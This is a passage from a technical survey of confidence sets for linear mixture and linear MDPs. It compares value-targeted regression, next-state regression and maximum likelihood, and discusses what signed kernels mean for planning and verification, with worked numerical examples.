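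*Improved Variance-Aware Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Linear Mixture MDP* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) removes almost all of the regret's dependence on the horizon. It assumes the kernel is the same at every step and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. For each direction in a fine net, the method discards every θ whose prediction errors add up to more than a bound based on their observed variance. The resulting confidence set is not an ellipsoid. The regret is of order d^4.5 √K + d⁵, with H appearing only in logarithms. With rewards on the same scale, the leading term for UCRL-VTR+ is √(d²H + dH²)·√K, which exceeds the new leading term only when H is above about d⁴, or 160,000 for d = 20. The method is also computationally inefficient because it has to search a set with no simple shape.

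### The cost of computing expected next values

Unlike LSVI-UCB, a mixture algorithm must evaluate V at states that don't appear in its data, because each of the d entries of φ_V(s,a) is a sum or integral over all possible next states. With 20 base models and a million states, computing a single φ_V(s,a) can take 20 million multiplications, and exact planning needs φ_V(s,a) for every state and action. UCRL-VTR+ is computationally efficient only if the learner has an oracle that computes these integrals or draws samples from the base models.

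The amount of computation needed for φ_V(s) depends on how many next states each base model allows. On the ring, it requires looking up only V(s) and V(s+1). In the inventory example, where base model k describes a demand for k items, each entry of φ_V is the value of one stock level. The sum over next states is trivial to compute in such problems, but planning still has to visit every state.

Zhou and colleagues give a sampling method for base models that spread probability over many next states, provided that each model factorises as P_i(s'|s,a) = μ_i(s,a)ψ_i(s'). The i-th entry of φ_V(s,a) is then μ_i(s,a) times Σ ψ_i(s')V(s'), and this sum does not depend on s or a. It can be estimated by drawing R states in proportion to ψ_i, with an error that shrinks like 1/√R. Each round of planning therefore needs V at only dR sampled states, which is 200,000 for d = 20 and R = 10,000, however large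 the state space is. The factorisation makes the model a bilinear MDP with a diagonal matrix M, so the method does not extend to mixtures in which each base model's next-state distribution depends on the current state.

### Offline data from a different environment

A shop that launches a new product has no sales data for it but may have years of data on similar products. Orders and demand determine next week's stock in the same way for all of them, so they share the same base models and differ only in the demand distribution θ. Zhang and Sinclair study this situation. The learner has N recorded trajectories from an old environment with weights θ_old, then plays K episodes in a new one with weights θ. It knows a bound Δ on the length of θ − θ_old.

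Their algorithm keeps two ellipsoids. One uses only the new data. The other pools old and new data, which pulls the estimate towards θ_old, so its radius has an extra term

Δ · λ_max/√(λ + λ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the old data's Gram matrix. Extended value iteration then runs over the intersection of the two ellipsoids, which is still a convex set. The targets for the old data need not come from planning. The analyst can choose functions V that spread the inputs φ_V over all directions.

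The extra term limits how much old data can help. If the old data cover all directions equally, the pooled ellipsoid shrinks towards a ball of radius Δ and no further. If the best-covered direction has 100 times as much data as the worst, the limit in the worst direction is about 100Δ. In the ring example, suppose we have plentiful, evenly spread data from an older ring and Δ = 0.05. The pooled radius is then close to 0.05, whereas 100 new transitions from each of the two informative states give a radius of 0.29. The new data alone reach a radius of 0.05 after about 4,600 transitions from each state, and from then on the old data add little.

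Zhang and Sinclair's regret bound is the smaller of two expressions, one for each ellipsoid, so it is never worse than their bound for the new data alone, which is of order BdH²√K. If the old data are well spread and B, d and H are treated as constants, the bound grows more slowly than √K when N exceeds K and Δ is below 1/√K, each by a factor of some power of K. The threshold for Δ makes sense because K new episodes alone can estimate θ to within about 1/√K. With N of order K² and Δ at most 1/K, the regret is logarithmic in K. For K = 1,000, this means about a million old trajectories and a shift of at most 0.001. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better when the old data are well spread.

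The protection against misleading old data depends on Δ being a correct bound on the shift. If the true shift is larger than Δ, the pooled ellipsoid may exclude the true θ. The intersection may then exclude θ too, even when the ellipsoid from the new data contains it.

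## How the regression target decides which parts of the model are learned

In a linear mixture MDP, the confidence ellipsoid can be so wide in some directions that it excludes no valid kernel. The width depends on the regression inputs, which in value-targeted regression depend on the value function. The same recorded transitions can therefore produce very different confidence sets when the regression targets differ.

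### Two outcomes with equal value

Suppose the drone first flies in open air. From state s, a northward gust carries it to e_1 and a southward gust to e_2, and it lands safely from both. Base model 1 always moves to e_1 and base model 2 always moves to e_2, so θ_1 and θ_2 are the probabilities of the two gusts. Let V be the probability of a safe landing, so V(e_1) = V(e_2) = 1 and the regression input is φ_V(s) = (1,1) for every transition.

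After 10,000 transitions with λ = 1, the Gram matrix is the identity plus 10,000 times a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues are 20,001 in the direction of θ_1 + θ_2 and 1 in the direction of θ_1 − θ_2. Every target is also 1, so we learn only that the two weights sum to about one, which we already knew. The estimate is about (0.5, 0.5) however often the wind blew north. With δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the radius formula from the previous section gives β of about 3.0. The valid kernels lie on the line segment from (1,0) to (0,1), whose ends are only 0.71 from the estimate, so the ellipsoid contains all of them. More data of the same kind would not help, because the smaller eigenvalue stays at 1.

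This does no harm in open air, where the gust's direction doesn't affect the landing. But suppose the same wind blows near a wall, where a southward gust causes a crash. The crash probability there is θ_2, and the ellipsoid allows any value from 0 to 1.

Next-state regression uses the same transitions differently. For each transition it has one equation per possible next state, with a target of 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The input for next state s' is the vector of probabilities that the base models give to it:

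φ(s'|s,a) = (P_1(s'|s,a), …, P_d(s'|s,a)).

Here the inputs are (1,0) for e_1 and (0,1) for e_2, so each transition adds the identity matrix to the Gram matrix. After 10,000 transitions, both eigenvalues are 10,001. If 9,000 of the gusts were northward, the estimate is about (0.90, 0.10). This estimate also applies near the wall, where the drone has never been.

Value-targeted regression cannot distinguish two weight vectors if, at every recorded state-action pair, their models give the same expected next value for the V in use at the time. Next-state regression can distinguish them unless their models give the same next-state distribution at every recorded pair, in which case no choice of V could distinguish them either.

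### RiverSwim and WideTree

The unlearned direction often doesn't matter to a learner that only has to maximize reward, because if V gives two outcomes equal value, their relative probability does not affect the plan. If the learner later discovers that one outcome is worse, V changes, and new transitions start to provide information about that probability. Ayoub and colleagues worry that a model fitted to imperfect value estimates might never become good enough, but their regret theorem rules this out for UCRL-VTR. They also argue that predicting one number is easier than modelling a high-dimensional next state.

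To separate the effect of the target from that of exploration, Ayoub and colleagues tested six algorithms, which combine three targets (next states, values, or both) with two ways of exploring. The optimistic algorithms are UC-MatrixRL, which fits next states and in a tabular MDP is essentially UCRL2; UCRL-VTR, which fits values; and UCRL-Mixed, which fits both. The other three, EG-Freq, EG-VTR and EG-Mixed, follow the best policy for their estimated model but take a random action with probability ε. Ayoub and colleagues tuned ε for each environment and averaged 10 runs for the optimistic algorithms and 30 for the others.

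Besides regret, they report a weighted model error,

Σ_{s,a} Σ_{s'} [N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)] · |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)|,

where N counts visits and transitions. A state-action pair that the learner has never tried adds nothing, so the measure does not penalise an algorithm for abandoning bad actions early. However, a pair tried once has as much weight as a pair tried a thousand times.

RiverSwim is a chain of states with a current. The learner starts at the left end, which has a small reward, and the right end has a large one. Swimming left always works. Swimming right usually leaves the learner in place, sometimes succeeds and occasionally moves it back. The chains had 3, 4 and 5 states, with horizons of 12, 16 and 20, and each run lasted 100,000 episodes. UCRL-VTR had lower regret than UC-MatrixRL, and for every algorithm that did not combine value targets with optimism, 100,000 episodes were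 barely enough to find a good policy. UCRL-VTR and UC-MatrixRL both ended with a small model error. EG-VTR ended with a large one and had much higher regret than UCRL-VTR.

Value targets therefore depend on exploration more than next-state targets do. A likely reason is that a learner with a flat value estimate gets nearly constant targets, so it learns little from them and the estimate stays flat. Optimistic bonuses make the targets vary because they differ between well-known and little-known states. Deliberate exploration is not always necessary, though. Ayoub and colleagues cite MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. It also builds its model mainly from value targets, and it does well without optimism.

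UCRL-Mixed computes both confidence bonuses, each with failure probability δ/2, and uses the smaller one at each state and action. On RiverSwim it almost always used the value-based bonus, and its regret was nearly the same as UCRL-VTR's. Ayoub and colleagues explain that next-state intervals shrink more slowly because the algorithm has to explore every transition, including those that lead to little reward.

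"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression" attributes the small model error of UCRL-VTR on RiverSwim to a peculiarity of that environment, and introduces WideTree to test this. Each episode has two steps. The learner first chooses to go from the initial state to s_2 or s_3, then picks one of two actions and moves to one of several terminal states. Every path through s_3 earns a reward of 1 and every path through s_2 earns 0, so only the first choice affects the reward. The terminal states below s_3 all have equal value, as do those below s_2, so the second layer reproduces the open-air example.

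UCRL-VTR quickly learned to choose s_3. Its model error was as large as that of EG-VTR, and the two curves coincide in the plots. UC-MatrixRL was slower to reach a good policy because it kept exploring the second layer. The regret of the algorithms with random actions grew linearly, as it must when ε is fixed. At ε = 0.1, a random action picks the wrong branch in 5% of episodes, which reduces the total reward by 50 units per thousand episodes.

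These environments are tiny, and WideTree was designed to favour value targets, but it is enough to show that low regret is not evidence of an accurate model. The kernel fitted by UCRL-VTR could give a badly wrong probability of ending in a particular terminal state.

### Regression on every next state

Some learning problems also require estimating the kernel itself. *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) studies a learner whose losses can change arbitrarily between episodes and who sees only the losses of the state-action pairs it visits. To estimate the loss of a pair, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability of visiting that pair. If it visits a pair in 1% of episodes, it multiplies each loss it observes there by 100. The visiting probability depends on the unknown kernel, so the learner instead uses the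 largest visiting probability under any kernel in its confidence set, plus a small constant. That largest probability is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the pair, which is the kind of bound a verifier needs.

Li and colleagues reject value-targeted regression for this problem because it ensures only that P̂V is close to PV for the value functions in use. This guarantee is enough when the learner sees the whole loss function after each episode, as in their work on changing rewards.

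Their alternative is the next-state regression from the open-air example, which they call a vector least-squares estimator because its target is a vector with one entry per state. In the notation above, with (s_i,a_i,s'_i) for the i-th transition,

Λ = λI + Σ_i Σ_{s'} φ(s'|s_i,a_i) φ(s'|s_i,a_i)ᵀ and θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ(s'_i|s_i,a_i).

The sum in Λ runs over all possible next states, while the sum in θ̂ includes only those that occurred. Each step h has its own regression.

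In the ring example from the previous section, the inputs at every state are (1,0) for staying and (0,1) for moving on. The 200 transitions include 62 stays and 138 moves, so with λ = 1 the estimate is (62/201, 138/201), about (0.31, 0.69). Both diagonal entries of Λ are 201, compared with 101 under value-targeted regression. Another 1,000 transitions from the far side of the ring would raise the entries from 201 to 1,201, but would add nothing to value-targeted regression if V is zero there.

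A transition ends in exactly one state, so the noise terms in the equations for different next states are dependent and sum to zero. The usual confidence theorem for ridge regression needs noise with mean zero given everything before it, so it does not apply if the equations of a single transition are added one after another. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback*, avoid the problem by keeping only one equation per transition, which is valid but discards the others. They choose the next state whose input has the largest norm in the inverse Gram matrix, which is the one the data describe worst, and record whether the process moved there.

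Li and colleagues keep all the equations by adapting an inequality from a retail problem, in which a shop displays several products and each customer buys at most one. The purchases are therefore dependent in the same way as the next states. The resulting Gram matrix is at least as large in every direction as the one from single equations, which makes the ellipsoid tighter.

Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, give the current form of the radius. For λ = 1 and t past episodes it is

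β = B + √(2 log(H/δ) + d log(4 + 4St/d)),

where S is the number of states, each input has length at most 1, and B ≥ 1 is a known bound on the length of θ. The number of states appears only inside a logarithm. With d = 20, H = 10, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the radius is 18.3 for a thousand states and 21.9 for a million.

For the drone in open air, with S = 3, d = 2 and H = 1, the radius is about 6.3. This is twice the radius under value-targeted regression, but both eigenvalues of Λ are now 10,001. The valid kernels in the ellipsoid have θ_1 within about 0.045 of the estimate, so the crash probability near the wall is between about 0.055 and 0.145.

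*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses a related method for parametric MDPs, whose transition probabilities are known expressions in a few unknown parameters. It pools the counts of all transitions that share an expression and uses one regression equation per distinct expression. On the ring, the "stay" transitions from all states would contribute to the same equation. The paper uses the ellipsoid as a baseline to compare with sets that have flat faces. Finding the worst case over an ellipsoid requires conic optimisation, which is harder than the linear programming needed for sets with flat faces.

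### Where the number of states enters

A small radius does not by itself bound the probability of visiting a state. For a given policy, let the occupancy width of a state-action pair be the gap between the largest and smallest probability of visiting it over the confidence set. Li and Tsuchiya use the result that the widths, added over all pairs and over K episodes of learning, are at most of order

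dS^{3/2}√(HK),

up to logarithms. (They write T for the number of episodes, so the bound appears as dS^{3/2}√(HT).) The states are divided into layers, one per step, and each transition leads to the next layer.

The proof by Li and colleagues shows where the powers of S arise. The estimate for a single transition is wrong by at most β‖φ(s'|s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹}, and the proof sums these errors over all possible next states at each step of the learner's path. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the norms at one step sum to at most about √(dK) times the square root of the size of the next layer. Over all steps, they sum to at most √(dHSK). Since β is of order √d, the total error is at most of order d√(HSK), which contains the first factor of √S.

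The remaining factor of S comes from how errors in single transitions affect later visits. An error in the probability of moving to s' changes the probability of visiting a later state x by at most that error times the chance of getting from s' to x. Under a single kernel, these chances sum to 1 over the states of a layer, so they sum to at most H over all states. But the upper bound for each x is a maximum over kernels, and a different kernel can attain it for each x. Each chance could then be close to 1, so their sum can only be bounded by S.

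In return, the bound allows the weights to vary between state-action pairs. The ellipsoid for a shared θ is not rectangular, and Cheng, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Policy Optimization for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, identify this as the main obstacle to updating the policy separately at each state. They let θ differ between pairs, as extended value iteration does, so a backward recursion over this larger set can compute the largest and smallest visiting probabilities. The larger set does not worsen the rate because the proof relies only on the error bounds for single transitions, which hold for every θ in the ellipsoid. Their regret bound was a factor of H larger than the best known one. Li and Tsuchiya removed that factor with a different policy update and kept the same sets.

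No width exceeds the probability of the action in that state, so the widths in one episode always sum to at most S. For d = 20, S = 1,000 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound, averaged over episodes, falls below this trivial limit after about four million episodes and below 1 after about 4 × 10¹². The sum covers every state, though, and a verifier checking one unsafe set needs only the widths of the states in it.

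Nobody has shown that this dependence on S is necessary. Zhao et al. prove a regret lower bound of order dH√K + √(HSAK), where A is the number of actions. The second term matches the regret incurred by estimating losses from partial feedback when the kernel is known, and the first does not depend on S. dS^{3/2}√(HK) exceeds dH√K by a factor of S^{3/2}/√H, or 10,000 in the example. Li and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on S can be eliminated, and identify the recursive form of the visiting probabilities as the main obstacle.

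Well-spread data already avoid this problem. If the base models are themselves transition kernels and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Λ, every valid kernel in the ellipsoid is within √d·β/√λ_min of the true one in total variation, at every state and action. The error in any reach probability is therefore at most H times this bound. The number of states affects the bound through log S in the radius β and through λ_min, which can be very small when transitions are spread over many states.

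Suppose a strong gust scatters the drone. Base model 1 now spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 northern landing spots, and base model 2 does the same over 5,000 southern ones. Each input has a single nonzero entry of 1/5,000. A transition adds 5,000 × (1/5,000)² = 1/5,000 to each diagonal entry of Λ, so after 10,000 transitions both entries are only 3. The radius is about 7.7, and the ellipsoid again contains every valid kernel. If 9,000 gusts were northward, the estimate is (0.60, 0.07), because the ridge penalty pulls it towards zero. A smaller penalty would correct the estimate but would not reduce the noise term in the radius. That term allows for noise as large as a coin toss's at each landing spot, although each spot has a probability of at most 1/5,000. The retail inequality originally accounted for the variance, and Li and colleagues simplified it for their purposes.

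With a suitable V, value-targeted regression can exclude more models here than next-state regression, even though it uses less information about each transition. If the analyst chooses V beforehand to be the indicator of the northern spots, the input is (1,0) for every transition. The first diagonal entry of Λ is then 10,001, and θ_1 is known to within about 0.03.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood, the method that FLAMBE uses to fit linear MDPs, avoids both failures. For mixture weights it maximises

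ℓ(θ) = Σ_i log(θ·φ(s'_i|s_i,a_i))

over nonnegative weights that sum to one. Each term needs only the base models' probabilities for the next state that occurred, so there is no sum over next states and no value function. The function ℓ is concave in θ, so a numerical search cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum.

In the open-air example, ℓ(θ) = 9,000 log θ_1 + 1,000 log θ_2, which is largest at (0.9, 0.1). When the gusts scatter the drone over 10,000 landing spots, every probability is divided by 5,000. This only subtracts a constant from ℓ, so the estimate and its uncertainty stay the same.

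A confidence set consists of all weights whose log-likelihood is within a threshold of the maximum. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) describes this construction for tabular MDPs, with data from a single run under a known policy. In that case, the observed transition frequencies maximize the likelihood. The set is statistically optimal in a precise sense, but it is not rectangular.

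For a strict mixture, one can find a valid threshold by averaging the likelihood over all possible weights. Under the true θ, the ratio of this average to the true likelihood has expectation 1 at every time, and the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. With two base models and n transitions, the average is at least the maximum divided by n + 1. The true weights therefore satisfy

ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ(θ̂) − log((n + 1)/δ)

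for all n simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. With d base models the threshold becomes log(1/δ) + (d − 1)log(n + 1). Neither threshold depends on the number of states, and both remain valid when a learning policy chooses the actions. For the 10,000 gusts and δ = 0.05, the set contains values of θ_1 within about 0.015 of 0.9. That is a third of the margin from next-state regression in the open-air example, and the margin is the same for the scattered landing spots.

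The same idea works for learning policies. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) combines likelihood-based confidence sets with optimistic planning and proves that the number of samples needed is polynomial for a wide range of problems, including many in which the learner cannot observe the full state. Under slightly stronger assumptions, a reward-free variant learns an approximate model from which one can compute near-optimal policies for all reward functions simultaneously. A value-targeted learner has no comparable guarantee, because its targets depend on the reward used in training.

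Maximum likelihood, unlike least squares, requires base models that give actual probabilities, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. This excludes mixtures of arbitrary known functions. Maximum likelihood also fails when something happens that the analyst thought impossible. If a single eastward gust takes the drone to a state where every base model has probability zero, the likelihood is zero for all weights, so maximizing it cannot distinguish between them. The analyst can at least see this failure, whereas least squares would still produce an ellipsoid, even though its guarantee would be void because no mixture matches the true kernel.

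### Choosing a target for a later question

If the analyst does not know the property when collecting the data, maximum likelihood is the best default for a strict mixture. Next-state regression is the alternative when the known functions are not probabilities or when an ellipsoid makes later computation easier, and it works best when each transition has few possible destinations. Neither method requires choosing a value function, so a property proposed afterwards does not affect the noise in the fit.

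The ellipsoid from value-targeted regression is also valid for properties chosen later, but it may be too wide to be useful. Refitting with a V suited to the new property requires a record of the transitions themselves. The Gram matrix and weight estimate are not enough, since in the open-air example they are identical for every wind direction. If V is chosen after looking at those transitions, the confidence theorem also no longer applies, for the same reason that LSVI-UCB needs a cover. An analyst can avoid this by fixing a list of test functions in advance, and Ayoub and colleagues note that their proofs allow several targets at once.

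Changing the regression target cannot make up for transitions that the learner never made. In WideTree, UCRL-VTR soon stops choosing s_2. Refitting the data it collected by maximum likelihood would recover the transitions below s_3, which it visits constantly, but would leave those below s_2 nearly unknown. UC-MatrixRL has higher regret because it keeps exploring, but its data would be far more useful for learning about s_2 later.

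## Estimated kernels that are not probability distributions

Maximum likelihood for a strict mixture always returns a valid kernel, because it searches only among nonnegative weights that sum to one. Least squares does not restrict the weights this way, so its estimated kernel can have negative entries, and the entries at a state and action need not sum to one. Such a signed kernel can still lead to a good policy.

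### A negative probability from two transitions

In the web-page example, the features of a page are its shares of sport and politics. Suppose the record contains two transitions, one from a page with features (1,0) to page x and one from a page with features (0.5,0.5) to page y. We want the next-page distribution for an all-politics page, which has features (0,1).

Since (0,1) = −1·(1,0) + 2·(0.5,0.5), unregularised least squares gives x a weight of −1 and y a weight of 2. These weights would be right for exact distributions, because the mixed page's distribution is the average of the sport and politics distributions, so the politics distribution is twice the mixed one minus the sport one. The estimate is correct on average, but here it is not a probability distribution because it uses a single observed transition in place of each exact distribution.

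Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives weights of about −0.09 and 0.36, which sum to 0.27. Without the penalty, the weights sum to one because the entries of every feature vector sum to one. The penalty lowers their sum by λφ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹μ(𝒮), where μ(𝒮) is the vector of the measures' total masses, here (1,1). This shortfall shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

Negative entries get closer to zero with more data, but they don't necessarily become rarer. Suppose the sport page leads to some page z with probability 0.2, the mixed page leads there with probability 0.1, and the politics page never does. Least squares estimates the politics page's entry for z as twice the mixed page's observed frequency minus the sport page's. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.023 after 1,000 transitions from each of the two sampled pages, and 0.0007 after a million from each. Its mean is 0 in both cases,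 so it is negative about half the time.

Cui and Yang (2020) prove a general version in *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?* They write each feature vector as a weighted sum of the sampled ones, and let L be the largest sum of absolute weights required for any state-action pair. L is 3 in the web-page example. Whenever L exceeds 1, there is a true model for which the estimate is invalid with probability above 1/3 at every sample size beyond some constant.

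### Mixture weights outside the valid range

In a linear mixture MDP, the confidence ellipsoid can extend beyond the valid weights even if its centre is valid. On the ring, about a thousand transitions from each of the two informative states reduce the radius of the disc to about 0.10. If the centre is (0.95, 0.05), the disc contains (1.02, −0.02), which is 0.099 from the centre. These weights give "probabilities" of 1.02 for staying in place and −0.02 for moving on. The disc also contains (1.02, 0.05), whose weights sum to 1.07.

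A negative weight does not always make the kernel invalid. Suppose the process stays in place 50% of the time under base model 1 and 60% of the time under base model 2. With weights (1.5, −0.5), it stays 45% of the time, which is a valid kernel that no strict mixture can produce. The valid range of θ therefore depends on the base models.

### Consequences for planning

A program cannot simulate a signed kernel directly, because it cannot draw a next state with probability −1. If the kernel assigns −1 to x and 2 to y, the program can instead draw x with probability 1/3 and y with probability 2/3, then multiply the outcome by −3 for x or 3 for y. This is correct on average, but after ten such steps each run carries a factor of plus or minus 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Because these large positive and negative values mostly cancel, a useful estimate of their average requires a very large number of runs.

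Computed probabilities can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The estimated probability of reaching an unsafe page from the politics page is 2 if y is the only unsafe page and −1 if x is.

A valid kernel is monotone, meaning that raising V at some states cannot lower [PV] anywhere. But if an estimated kernel puts a weight of −1 on a state x, raising V(x) by 0.1 lowers the estimated expectation by 0.1. Standard planning methods rely on monotonicity and on a valid kernel never enlarging the largest error in V. Cui and Yang note that a signed kernel can lack both properties, in which case an optimal policy may not exist.

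How fast errors grow depends on the sum of the absolute weights. If V(x) is too low by ε and V(y) is too high by ε, the estimate for the politics page is too high by 3ε. If the same pattern recurs at every step, an error of 0.001 grows to about 59 in ten steps. For the ring's weights of (1.02, −0.02), the absolute sum is only 1.04, but an error can still grow sevenfold over 50 steps. Cui and Yang mention earlier work by Zanette and colleagues that limits the sum to 1 + 1/H, which keeps growth over H steps below a factor of 2.72.

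The norm in the confidence bound indicates where this is a risk. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute weights on n recorded transitions sum to at most √n‖φ(s,a)‖, with the norm taken in Λ⁻¹. In a direction that every transition covers, the norm is about 1/√n, so the sum cannot be much above 1. Large sums occur when the estimate extrapolates to features that the data cover poorly.

### Why regret bounds survive

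LSVI-UCB uses a signed kernel of this type implicitly, yet its regret bound holds. The error recursion for reach probabilities, which works for the values of any fixed policy, explains why. It averages the later error V̂_{k+1} − V_{k+1} under the true kernel P, which cannot enlarge it, and P̂ appears only in [(P̂ − P)V̂_{k+1}], which the value-level guarantee bounds directly. One can also split the error as

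V̂_k − V_k = [(P̂ − P)V_{k+1}] + [P̂(V̂_{k+1} − V_{k+1})],

where P̂ multiplies the later error and can triple it. An analyst who can bound the estimation error only for the true value function has to use this version. LSVI-UCB has a bound for the functions it computes, so it can use the other one.

Capping those functions at H keeps them in the range that the bound requires, but the value-level guarantee is still needed. Without it, an error of 0.001 that triples at each step would exceed a cap of 1 after seven steps, making the capped value useless.

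The backward induction which proves that LSVI-UCB's values are upper bounds also needs monotonicity only for the true kernel P, because the bonus covers the difference between P̂ and P.

Ayoub and colleagues explicitly allow signed kernels in the model family for UCRL-VTR. They explain that some families can be described compactly only if they include invalid kernels. In a bilinear MDP, for instance, the set of all d × d' matrices M is easy to describe, but the subset that gives valid probabilities at every state may not be. The true kernel must belong to the family, and it must be valid because it generates the data. The other members only have to predict expected values.

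Their analysis assumes that every model in the family has an optimal value function bounded by H, which signed kernels do not guarantee. Suppose a marked state on the ring has reward 1, the other states have reward 0, and the horizon is 2. With weights (1.02, −0.02), the value of the marked state is 1 + 1.02 = 2.02, which exceeds H. A family with signed members therefore needs either a cap on the values or a restriction that keeps them in range.

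### Planning with signed kernels

Planning can also be stable without a cap if the weights are well behaved at the right states. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) studies discounted MDPs and approximates the transition kernel by a product QR, which need not be a valid kernel. The map R reduces a value function V to a list of numbers, and Q converts that list into an expected next value for each state and action. The reference model for a linear MDP has this form, where R evaluates V at the recorded next states and Q applies the regression weights.

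Value iteration in such a model only has to update the values at the recorded next states, because every expectation depends on those values alone. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári show that it converges to a unique solution if, at each of these states and for every action, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. At other states, the sums only need to be bounded.

Suppose in the web-page example that x is 80% sport and y is 60% sport. The weights on x and y are then 0.6 and 0.4 at page x, and 0.2 and 0.8 at page y. Each pair of weights is nonnegative and sums to one, so value iteration converges. The weights at the politics page are still −1 and 2, which can triple any error in the values of x and y, but the algorithm uses them only once, after it has found those values.

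Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also bound the loss from using the resulting policy in the true system. Let U be the value function computed from the model, and let ε be the model's largest error in the expected next value of U. The policy's value is then within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the optimum at every state. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.18. The bound holds however large the model's errors are for other functions. If ε is zero, for example, U satisfies the true Bellman equation and is therefore the optimal value function.

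An alternative bound uses the model's errors on two true value functions, that of the optimal policy and that of the chosen one. For each function V, it adds

γ‖(P − QR)V‖ + (Bγ²/(1 − γ))‖R(P − QR)V‖,

where both norms are largest absolute values. The factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies only the errors at the recorded next states. With γ = 0.9, B = 3, an error of 0.01 in general and one of 0.001 at the recorded next states, the expression is about 0.033. These results require R to read values at individual states, with at most a nonnegative rescaling. If R averages over states, as in many methods that group similar states together, the bounds need additional error terms.

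Cui and Yang show that value iteration can work even when the features satisfy only the bound L on absolute weights. They assume the learner can sample from any state-action pair, as with a simulator. Value iteration gives an ε-optimal policy after on the order of 1/(1 − γ) rounds if the number of samples per chosen pair is of order L²/ε², times a polynomial in 1/(1 − γ) and a logarithm. The guarantee covers only value iteration, because different planning methods may return very different policies from the same signed kernel.

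These results guarantee a good policy, but a set of models used for verification must still either contain only valid kernels or come with bounds that account for the invalid ones.

### Intersecting with the valid parameters

The most direct repair is to discard every θ in the ellipsoid that gives an invalid kernel, as Zhou and colleagues do before planning. The true kernel is valid, so this never removes the true parameter, and the failure probability stays at δ. On the ring, a disc of radius 0.10 around (0.95, 0.05) shrinks to the valid weights with θ_1 between about 0.88 and 1.

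Validity is a condition at every state. In general θ has to satisfy

Σ θ_i P_i(s'|s,a) ≥ 0 for every s, a and s',

and the entries must sum to one at every state-action pair. With 1,000 states and 10 actions there are ten million inequalities, and a continuous state space has infinitely many. The sums are less of a problem, because they are linear equations in d unknowns and at most d of them can be independent. If the base models are genuine kernels, they all reduce to Σ θ_i = 1.

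Many inequalities can be redundant. On a ring of any size, only θ_1 ≥ 0 and θ_2 ≥ 0 matter. For a strict mixture, the analyst can impose nonnegative weights directly with d inequalities. But this may exclude the true kernel if the model allows real weights, as in the example with weights (1.5, −0.5).

Planning is also slower over the intersection. The maximum of θ·φ_V(s,a) over an ellipsoid alone has a closed form, but over the intersection it requires a convex optimisation at each state, action and step. An analyst can start with the ellipsoid, check the solution for negative entries and add only the inequalities it violates. Stopping early is safe because omitting constraints leaves a larger set that still contains the true kernel. Confirming that no violation remains requires checking every triple (s,a,s') or finding a structural argument that covers them all.

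For a linear MDP, Neu and Pike-Burke's rectangular set contains only probability distributions, so it needs no correction. A single matrix of measures, by contrast, must satisfy φ(s,a)·μ(s') ≥ 0 for every s, a and s', where μ(s') is a separate unknown vector for each next state.

If the modelling assumptions hold, the intersection of the ellipsoid with the set of valid θ contains the true kernel's parameter with probability at least 1 − δ. If the intersection is empty, either the assumptions are wrong or the ellipsoid has missed the true parameter in a low-probability event.

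### Projection and renormalisation

Projection replaces an invalid estimate with the nearest valid one. The norm used to measure distance determines whether the original confidence radius remains valid. If it is the norm ‖·‖_Λ that defines the ellipsoid, projection onto the convex set of valid parameters cannot move the estimate further from any valid θ, including the true one. An ellipsoid of the same radius around the projected estimate therefore contains the true θ whenever the original ellipsoid does.

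Euclidean distance does not have this property. Suppose that 10,000 regression inputs are (1,0) and ten are (0,1), with λ = 1, and that the estimate is (0.95, 0.15). The weights must sum to one, so the projection must remove 0.10. Euclidean projection subtracts 0.05 from each weight and gives (0.90, 0.10). Projection in the Λ norm subtracts almost all of the 0.10 from the second weight, which is poorly estimated, and gives about (0.95, 0.05).

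With δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the UCRL-VTR radius formula gives β of about 3.1. An ellipsoid of this radius around the Euclidean projection only allows θ_1 up to about 0.93, so it would exclude a true weight of 0.95. Adding the Λ-norm distance that the estimate moved to the radius makes Euclidean projection safe, but that distance is about 5 here, so the ellipsoid becomes much wider.

In a linear MDP, the estimate at each state-action pair can be replaced with any probability distribution that satisfies the value-level bounds for the test functions. At least one such distribution exists when the true distribution satisfies the bounds. By the triangle inequality, the replacement's errors on those functions are then at most twice the original bound. The new kernel may no longer be linear in the features, and finding it requires solving an optimisation problem at each state-action pair.

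Renormalising an estimated kernel takes little computation. In *Modelling transition dynamics in MDPs with RKHS embeddings*, Grünewälder, Lever and colleagues (2012) use a form of ridge regression that compares states and actions through a similarity function. For their theoretical analysis, they divide each weight by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The absolute weights then sum to one, so a discounted Bellman update multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most γ, and value iteration converges.

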